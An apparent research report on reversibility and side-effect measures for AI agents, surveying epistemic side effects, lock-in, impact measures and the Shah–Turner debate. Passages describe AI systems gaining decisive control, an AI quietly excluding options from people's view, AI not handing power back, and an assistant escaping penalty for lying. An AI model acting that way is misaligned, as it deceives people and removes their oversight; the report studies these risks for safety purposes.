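The reward in "Be Considerate" depends only on the state, as if everyone could see all of it. But a colleague who knows where the archived folder is can reach it in one step, while one who doesn't may have to search for perhaps an afternoon.

Klassen and colleagues extend the method to epistemic side effects, which they define as side effects on what agents know or believe, where knowledge has to be true. These side effects can be harmful when they create false beliefs or leave people ignorant, as when a robot moves things to places people don't know about. True beliefs can also lead to harm, as when a virtual assistant tells Bob that the mall is open during a pandemic, and Bob goes there and catches the disease.

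The change to the formula is small. Instead of $V(s')$, the agent uses $V(h,s')$, where $h$ is everything the person has observed so far. The history determines what the person will do, and the state determines what happens when they do it. On reaching a final state, the agent receives

$$\alpha_1\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb{E}_{V \sim P}\bigl[V(h,s')\bigr].$$

In the experiments, a robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from another to cook a meal. Afterwards, a person comes in who didn't watch the robot and can't see into closed cupboards. The table shows how much reward the person lost because of the robot's actions.

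| Situation | New method | No auxiliary reward | Robot assumes the person sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person needs dishes and will check both cupboards | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Person needs utensils and will check both cupboards | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Person needs dishes but will check only one cupboard | 0 | Task impossible | 0 |
| The robot's shortest path knocks over a "Wet Floor" sign | 0 | 10 | 10 |
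| An open cupboard reveals food that has expired | 0 | 8 | 8 |

With the new method, the robot put everything back where the person expected it, went around the sign and closed the cupboard. Without an auxiliary reward, the robot left the dishes in the same wrong cupboard in the first and third rows. The person who would look in a second cupboard lost 7, and the person who wouldn't look there could never finish. How reversible the change was therefore depended on both the kitchen and the habits of the person who had to recover from it.

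Klassen and colleagues wrote the person's possible policies by hand, so the robot didn't have to learn how people search. They suggest that future systems might infer people's values from their behaviour. They also acknowledge that the method has no explicit model of beliefs, so the robot is penalized for causing a false belief only if that belief lowers someone's expected return. An assistant could therefore escape a penalty for lying to a colleague about why the folder disappeared. Penalizing every change in belief would be too strict, because the assistant would have a reason not to tell the team that a folder had moved. Penalizing only false beliefs would be better, but it would stop an assistant from helping with a surprise party.

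Both methods also assume that the agent finishes before anyone else acts, so nobody replies to it, makes an agreement with it or decides whether to rely on it again. The experiments therefore couldn't test trust or promises, which matter mostly because of such later dealings. Disclosure counts only if it lowers a return that the designer has included, which again leaves out the colleague whose medical note a stranger has read.

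### How adoptions add up

Some social changes are hard to reverse even though nobody took an irreversible step. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur described how this happens when a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns. In his model, people arrive in random order and each chooses between two technologies.

Suppose the teams in a large company choose, one at a time, between the old filing system and a new one that the assistant has set up. Half the teams prefer the old system by 2 and half prefer the new one by 2. Each team already using a system makes it worth 0.5 more to the next team. Once either system is five teams ahead, its lead is worth 2.5, which outweighs any team's preference for the other, so every later team chooses it. This takes 25 choices on average, and which system gets ahead is a matter of chance.

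Teams in Arthur's model don't switch later. If they could, and all $n$ teams were using the new system, one that preferred the old system would lose $0.5(n-1) - 2$ by going back alone:

| Teams using the new system | Loss from switching back alone |
|---|---|
| 2 | −1.5 (a gain) |
| 5 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 17.5 |
| 100 | 47.5 |

Each new adopter adds 0.5 to the loss, though any single adoption can be reversed. If all 100 teams went back together, those that preferred the old system would gain 2 each and the rest would lose 2 each, not counting the work of moving the files. The main obstacle is that no team wants to go first. A program that assessed the assistant's 100 recommendations one at a time could rate them all as easy to undo.

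The result depends on the benefit continuing to grow. If it levelled off after three teams, a lead would never be worth more than 1.5, and teams would go on choosing the system they preferred.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) gives railway gauges as a historical example of this kind of lock-in. In Britain, Parliament set a standard gauge with the Gauge Act of 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory did much to make the British gauge standard there. So railways can change gauge together, although in the American case it took a war to speed up the change.

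### Reversing a technology

In *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, Bergen (2017) calls a technology reversible only if a society can stop developing and deploying it and can also undo its undesirable outcomes. These outcomes include institutions and ideas as well as machines and waste. They make certain actions easy, and people sustain the outcomes by taking those actions. Bergen calls this a circuit of reproduction. The circuit is easier to break when some of its parts conflict and when opponents have enough information, money and legal power to exploit the conflict.

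Bergen applied this framework to the early decades of nuclear power in three countries, with three different results.

In India, a government department that reported directly to the prime minister ran both civil and military nuclear research, largely in secret. The plan its founder, Homi Bhabha, proposed in 1954 still guided the programme decades later. Opponents had few ways to find out about problems and fewer to act on them, and Bergen judges nuclear technology largely irreversible there.

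France reversed part of its nuclear programme. The electricity company EDF argued that the country should judge reactors by the price of their electricity, not by whether the design was French. EDF took over building power stations and eventually replaced the French gas-cooled design with an American water-cooled one, but France continued to use nuclear power.

In the United States, private companies had promised safe, cheap nuclear power. Stricter safety rules raised the cost, and new environmental laws gave opponents more ways to challenge plants in court. By the end of the 1970s, applications for new plants had stopped. The country therefore met the first condition, but it did not meet the second because existing plants kept running and nobody had an adequate solution for the waste.

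Bergen recommends preventing a technology's supporters from gaining too much of the power and information, and keeping alternatives viable. This has a drawback, as Bergen recognises, because people get useful work out of a technology by building routines and organisations around it. A company could easily remove an assistant that it had never allowed to do anything important, but it would also have gained little from using it.

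The three cases are better evidence of how countries become locked in than of how they get out. Bergen deliberately studied programmes that proved hard to reverse and left out Italy and Germany, which abandoned nuclear power after the disasters at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

### Taking decisions back from AI

The same two conditions apply to AI systems that make decisions for people. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, tries to measure how close a group is to being unable to take its decisions back. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing on it, and minimal if losing any one member would end that power. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal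 ones are, and who belongs to them.

Consider a committee of five that decides by majority vote. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten. If the company replaces people on the committee with AI systems one by one, the composition of these coalitions changes as follows:

| AI members | All human | Mixed | All AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
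| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first replacement removes six of the ten all-human coalitions, although people still hold four of the five votes. After the third replacement, people can't decide anything without an AI member's support.

Moon and Boudreaux describe two other ways for people to lose control. Organisations can remove people from decisions without giving AI systems a vote, or an AI system can choose which options people see. In the second case, the committee could remain entirely human and the counts in the table wouldn't change. In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls this route the most subtle, because people wouldn't know which options the AI had excluded. An auditor would have to examine the excluded options as well as the votes.

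Moon and Boudreaux treat the model's end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice, as the point of irreversibility. This condition alone doesn't imply that people have lost control, because five people who decide everything unanimously also have only one minimal coalition, all five of them. The danger depends on who is in the coalition and whether anyone else can change the rules.

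Boudreaux's reasons for expecting the end state to last are empirical. AI systems in control would have to decide to hand power back, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from many connected institutions would be costly. An economic model that MIT describes gives some support to the worry about skills. In the model, when AI answers are very accurate, individuals have less reason to learn for themselves, and the general knowledge people share declines. The model has a tipping point because general knowledge lasts only if people keep learning.

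*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses separate quantities for how much control people have and whether they could regain it. The first is the level of human influence at a given time, from 0 to 1. The second is the probability, under stated conditions, that people keep or regain meaningful influence. A low value of either doesn't establish that a loss is irreversible. That also requires an explanation of why no realistic means of restoration remains.

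Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, and to preserve the expertise and institutions needed to do so. A company could test this by switching its assistant off for a week and seeing whether staff can still find files and run the payroll. The test would give better evidence than a written plan, just as a trial restoration from a backup does. RAND is also developing "agency audits" and suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations. A falling rate would be hard to interpret on its own, since people may have stopped checking or the recommendations may have improved.

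### Losing influence without losing a vote

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control even if they kept every vote. In their account, economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to run. Workers receive about 60% of US national income. Governments need taxpayers, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI systems do this work more cheaply, people lose the influence that comes from being needed. Companies and countries that keep people in these roles are then at a competitive disadvantage.

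Kulveit and colleagues call the possible loss of influence "effectively irreversible" because the usual remedies weaken one another. For example, voters could ask the state to share out the profits from AI, but they would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. If the state later ignored them, they could not withhold work it needed or count on human police to hesitate before breaking up a protest. Counting decisive coalitions would miss much of this, since the same people could still hold the same votes. But these counts are easier to check than a general loss of influence, which Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge is hard to measure.

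Jedlička objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. People who lose their jobs or influence are likely to organise, as English textile workers did when they broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and as Hollywood writers did when they struck in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička also objects that Kulveit and colleagues assume events will follow much the same course everywhere, although the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently.

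These objections make a smooth loss of human power less likely, but they don't show that people could regain it afterward. Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, but expect AI surveillance and policing to make it less effective. Jedlička's historical examples are inconclusive because the machine-breakers had little lasting success and faced a government that still needed human soldiers.

Uneven adoption bears more directly on reversibility, because countries that adopted AI slowly would still have people who knew how to run a ministry or a power grid without it, and other countries could relearn these skills from them. This would help only if the slower countries withstood the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and if the people who had lost control were still free to ask for help.

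## Whether one number can measure reversibility

Whenever an agent acts, it trades some caution for some usefulness. An assistant that spends ten minutes copying a folder before overwriting it has in effect decided that the extra safety is worth the time. A single reversibility score lets a designer set this tradeoff in advance, check it in the logs and change it if the results are bad.

A score also keeps an agent's decisions consistent. Suppose an assistant spends ten minutes on one folder to cut the risk of losing it by one percentage point, but won't spend five minutes on an equally valuable folder to cut the risk by two points. The opposite choices would have saved five minutes and lowered the total risk by one more point. An assistant that always trades time against risk at the same rate can't make this mistake.

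### Two actions in opposite orders

Suppose the assistant can clear old files off a drive in two ways. It can move them to a tape in a vault and always restore them at a cost of 40. Or it can put them in a recycle bin and restore them at a cost of 1, but one time in ten someone will have emptied the bin and the files will be gone. Either recovery takes one step.

| Measure | Vault | Bin | More reversible |
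|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted reachability | 1 | 0.9 | Vault |
| Discounted reachability, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 0.95 | 0.86 | Vault |
| Best-case reversal cost | 40 | 1 | Bin |
| Worst-case reversal cost | 40 | No certain way back | Vault |
| Expected cost, files worth 100 | 40 | 11 | Bin |
| Expected cost, files worth 1,000 | 40 | 101 | Vault |

The last two rows count lost files as a cost. If the files are worth $v$, the expected cost is 40 for the vault and $1 + 0.1v$ for the bin, so the order changes at $v = 390$. The chance that anyone will want the files back doesn't affect the order, because it multiplies both costs equally.

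This rules out any score that depends only on the chance, cost and time of recovery. Such a score must rank the vault and the bin in the same order for everyone, but a team whose files are worth 100 should prefer the bin, and a team whose files are worth 1,000 should prefer the vault, so its ranking is wrong for one of them.

A designer who knows $v$ should probably use expected cost, and a defender of single scores could reasonably argue that the other rows are rough substitutes for it. But expected cost combines reversibility with severity, so shredding the only copy of an old lunch menu scores better than putting a contract in the vault. Other scores depend on hidden choices too, such as how the designer counts states or measures the distance between them.

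### What a partial order keeps

A designer could instead keep the scores separate and rank one action above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. This gives a partial order, which can leave some pairs of actions unranked.

For the shared folder, the separate scores could be the chance of recovery, the time it takes, the content missing afterwards and what outsiders have learned. Archiving ranks above overwriting on the first three and ties on the fourth, and it ranks above sending on the fourth and ties on the rest. Overwriting and sending can't be ranked against each other, because overwriting loses the last day's edits while sending gives the contents to the client. The partial order still places archiving above both without weighting the scores, which is enough for an assistant that can do its task by archiving.

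Each added score makes it harder to rank actions. If two actions had $k$ unrelated scores with no ties, one action would score higher on all of them with probability $2^{1-k}$, which is 1/2 for two scores but only 1/16 for five. Real scores tend to rise and fall together, so the actual probability is probably higher. The partial order doesn't settle the choice between the vault and the bin.

The agent still has to act when two actions are unranked. It can ask a person, though people may tire of answering. It can also pick either action, but a series of such picks can leave it worse off. Suppose the assistant plans to use the vault, switches to the bin, and then switches to a second vault where recovery costs 45. Neither switch is to an option ranked below the one it replaces, but the final plan is worse than the first. The assistant can avoid this by remembering the options it has turned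 down and refusing any option worse than one of them.

A range of values is a useful compromise. If the team can say only that the files are worth between 500 and 2,000, the vault has the lower expected cost throughout the range and the assistant can go ahead. If the range is 100 to 1,000, which option has the lower expected cost depends on a judgement the team hasn't made, so the assistant can ask whether the files are worth more than 390.

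### Shah's three conditions

The value of the files has to come from people, and some researchers hoped to avoid depending on such judgements. In 2018, when Turner first proposed attainable utility preservation, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that an impact measure probably couldn't meet three conditions at once:

- It is objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values.
- It is safe, meaning that it prevents every catastrophic plan.
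- It still lets the AI system do useful things.

Shah believed this without claiming to have proved it, and didn't think the argument was strong enough that everyone should accept it.

A penalty can easily meet the first two conditions alone. Suppose an agent can get a reward of at most 1 from its task and gets 0 for doing nothing. If the penalty for doing anything else is 2, acting leaves the agent with at most −1, so it does nothing. This penalty is objective and safe, but it rules out useful work. A penalty of zero is objective and allows useful work, but it doesn't prevent any catastrophes.

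Shah's example was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe if people had cared above all about human superiority at games, but an objective measure, which ignores values, would give it the same score either way. The argument seems to assume that what counts as a catastrophe depends on people's values, and that nearly every useful action would be a catastrophe under some set of values. An objective measure that is safe under all of them would therefore block nearly every useful action.

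Turner replied that impact is relative to what agents can attain. A program can beat people at Go and still leave them able to win later, if only by switching it off. Turner gave the example of imaginary robots that care only about collecting pebbles. If all their pebbles turned into another kind of stone, the change would be terrible for them and trivial for anyone else. An asteroid hitting the Earth, however, would matter to everyone living there, including the robots, because it would kill them and leave them unable to pursue any goal. On this view, a measure can detect impact that matters to everyone without a list of human values, and most real catastrophes have that kind of impact.

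This reply weakens the third premise, since a measure no longer has to protect every conceivable value. But the reply assumes that people have no important goals like "never let this happen, even once". Turner argued that they don't, while another participant suggested never causing extreme suffering as one such goal. The folder is a more ordinary example, because a single disclosure breaks the duty to keep a client's files confidential, even if everyone can still do everything they could do before. Turner's assumption therefore seems reasonable when the concern is extinction, but wrong for much office work.

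The same difference affects how a designer would set the penalty. Turner advises starting with a high penalty and lowering it gradually. This avoids catastrophe if a catastrophic plan needs, say, ten times as much power as a reasonable one, because the agent will find the reasonable plan first. There may be such a gap between tidying a drive and taking over the world, but there is none between archiving a folder and sending it, since each takes a single command.

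Turner also warned against declaring the three conditions incompatible, because earlier claims that parts of the problem were impossible had proved wrong. Shah agreed that the wording had been too strong but still, reasonably, wanted anyone proposing a measure to explain why the argument didn't apply to it. Turner later suggested, with low confidence, that designers might have to give up large effects, independence from any particular description of the world, or independence from values. Turner also gave a 25% chance that a simple formula for avoiding catastrophe exists.

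Another response is to give up strict objectivity. Krakovna told AXRP that Shah was largely right, but thought an impact measure would still be worthwhile if it needed less information about human preferences than learning all of them would. Armstrong agreed, because people with very different values can often agree on what counts as a low impact. Turner worried that impact measures matter most if attempts to teach AI systems human values fail, and a measure that relies on the same teaching could fail too.

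The disagreement is partly about whether a little information about values is much more reliable than a full account of them. It plausibly is in the folder example, because a designer can know that medical notes should stay private without knowing how the company ranks everything else. Turner's later work also uses some information about values. One chapter of the thesis treats avoiding side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its objective only after it has begun to act. The AI does best by preparing for a range of plausible objectives, and someone has to decide which objectives are plausible.

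### Losses that no payment makes good

Human values may not fit on one scale, even if a designer is willing to use them. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, calls a loss irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, if what people can do isn't enough, or perhaps if outsiders can never know whether it is enough. A measure of reachability covers the first case and a measure of residue covers the second. The third is harder for any program to measure, because only the person who suffered the loss can tell how much of it remains.

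Some of these losses are also incommensurable, meaning that people don't value what they lost on the same scale as money or other goods. *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law* (Sunstein, 1994) distinguishes this claim from the claim that people value things in several ways that don't reduce to a single larger value. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) applies the idea to nature. Someone who treated a species, a beach and a friendship as equivalent to sums of money would have an odd understanding of all three. If engineers replaced a wild river with an artificial watercourse, some people would say the river was still gone, because they valued its origins and history.

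Such losses are hard to score with a single number. Suppose a team can't say whether leaking a colleague's medical note is worse than losing five days of everyone's work. If the two had equal scores, any improvement to one would put it ahead, so losing only four days' work would have to be better than the leak. But the team may find that comparison just as hard. In that case, single numbers can't represent the team's judgement, but a partial order can, because it allows some pairs to go unranked.

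Another explanation is that one loss really is worse and the team doesn't know which. A correct number then exists, but if a program simply picks one, its result is still more precise than anyone's knowledge justifies.

A loss can be incommensurable without being infinitely bad. Sunstein points out that people trade such goods all the time. They pay a certain amount to protect a species, and no more, and they take some precautions for their children but not others. He accepts that people can't avoid putting at least an implicit price on these goods in making such choices. An assistant that gave a leak infinite weight could never connect to a network, because every connection carries some tiny risk of one.

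The best argument for using a single score is that an agent's choices will imply some weighting of risks against benefits whether or not the designer writes one down. However, a trade-off implied by one decision is different from a fixed weighting that a program applies to every decision. People who accept a small risk of a leak to meet one deadline haven't agreed to make the same trade-off a thousand times, or on behalf of a colleague they never asked.

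People also disagree about how often the problem arises. According to *Sunstein on Irreparability, Irreversibility, and Injunctions* (2018), a post on the law blog Comparative Patent Remedies, Sunstein's draft said that a claim of distinctive harm may need support from a second claim, that courts can't value the loss in money and won't be able to later. Sidak's *Is Harm Ever Irreparable?* responds to this general line of thought by arguing that statistical methods can usually estimate the harm in business disputes with reasonable confidence. Each view seems right for different files in the same folder. If the client learns the company's prices, an economist could estimate the lost profit, but nobody could expect the colleague to accept a figure for the medical note as the whole of the loss.

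Courts already handle such losses without reducing them to one score. Before granting a preliminary injunction, which stops someone from acting until the case is over, an American court must find that the harm would be both irreparable and serious. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to let judges presume irreparable harm in environmental cases, although it noted that money can seldom make up for environmental damage. Judges have to weigh the harms on each side in the particular case. A designer could similarly have the agent report severity and recoverability separately and flag losses that money wouldn't make up for, but someone would still have to weigh the harms.

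### When reversibility favours the status quo

An agent that treats reversibility as good in itself will tend to leave things as they are, even when the current situation is bad. Waiting can also close off options, so a penalty for irreversibility that applies only to actions biases the agent towards the status quo.

Who benefits from the delay also matters. Lichtman (2007) argues in *Irreparable Benefits* that courts count the irreparable harm from a mistaken injunction but ignore the irreparable benefit to the party that wrongly won it. If a court wrongly stops a firm from selling a product for a year, the firm may lose customers for good and its rival may keep them. Similarly, if an assistant puts off correcting an overcharge because the refund would be hard to take back, the client loses the use of the money and the company gains it. A measure of what people lose by acting would miss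 both the client's loss and the company's gain. Sunstein adds that the burden of keeping options open may fall on the people least able to bear it.

Commitments pose a different problem, because being hard to take back can make them valuable. Sunstein calls this "precommitment value" and gives the example of Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. A constitution works in a similar way when it takes some choices away from later governments.

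Suppose an assistant orders a custom part for a company. The order is worth 25 to the company. There is a 50% chance that a rival supplier will later offer a deal worth 10 more. The first supplier has to spend 30 on tools before it can make the part, and will receive 50 on delivery.

| | Order the company can cancel | Binding order |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the company if the supplier accepts | 30 | 25 |
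| Supplier's expected profit | −5 | 20 |
| Does the supplier accept? | No | Yes |
| Actual value to the company | 0 | 25 |

An assistant that assumes the supplier will accept will choose the order it can cancel, because the chance to switch is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. But the supplier will refuse because it would lose money on average, and the company will get nothing. A cancellation fee above 10 would solve this by making it unprofitable for the company to cancel. The deal therefore depends on a high reversal cost, which most of the measures in this report would penalize.

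Calculating option value correctly would avoid this error, because the assistant would predict how the supplier responds to each kind of order. But the usual formulas assume that the rest of the world is fixed, or at least unaffected by whether the agent can change its mind. That is reasonable when the agent is moving a vase, but it is wrong when the outcome depends on a supplier, an employee or a country deciding whether to trust a treaty, since they may act differently if they know the agent can back out.

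The best defence of a preference for reversible actions is that it is meant for agents that make mistakes and have incomplete instructions. A designer only has to think that people should be the ones to make lasting changes to the status quo, not that the status quo is good. The assistant can draft the binding order and a manager can sign it, which takes the company a few minutes and leaves the value of the commitment intact. Acting first and correcting later also has a downside. *Doing the Public a Disservice* (Newman, 2015) draws on behavioural economics to argue that society ends up worse off when a court grants people a right and a higher court takes it away than if the first court had waited. If the same is true of other benefits, restoring the earlier state doesn't fully undo a change that people have welcomed.

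People's attachment to the status quo can also keep an agent's mistakes in place. In a 1989 case that Sunstein discusses, the American judge Stephen Breyer warned of an "instinct not to tear down projects once they are built". Officials are less likely to abandon a nearly complete project than one that has barely begun, even if they have the same legal power to stop either. An assistant's new filing system could last for years for the same reason, even if everyone agrees it would be easy to reverse. This is a reason for an agent to ask before making a large change rather than rely on people to undo it.

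The defence is much weaker if the person who must approve the assistant's action is slow to answer or gains from the delay. A manager who doesn't want to refund the client can leave the request unread, and the assistant's caution then benefits the manager at the client's expense.
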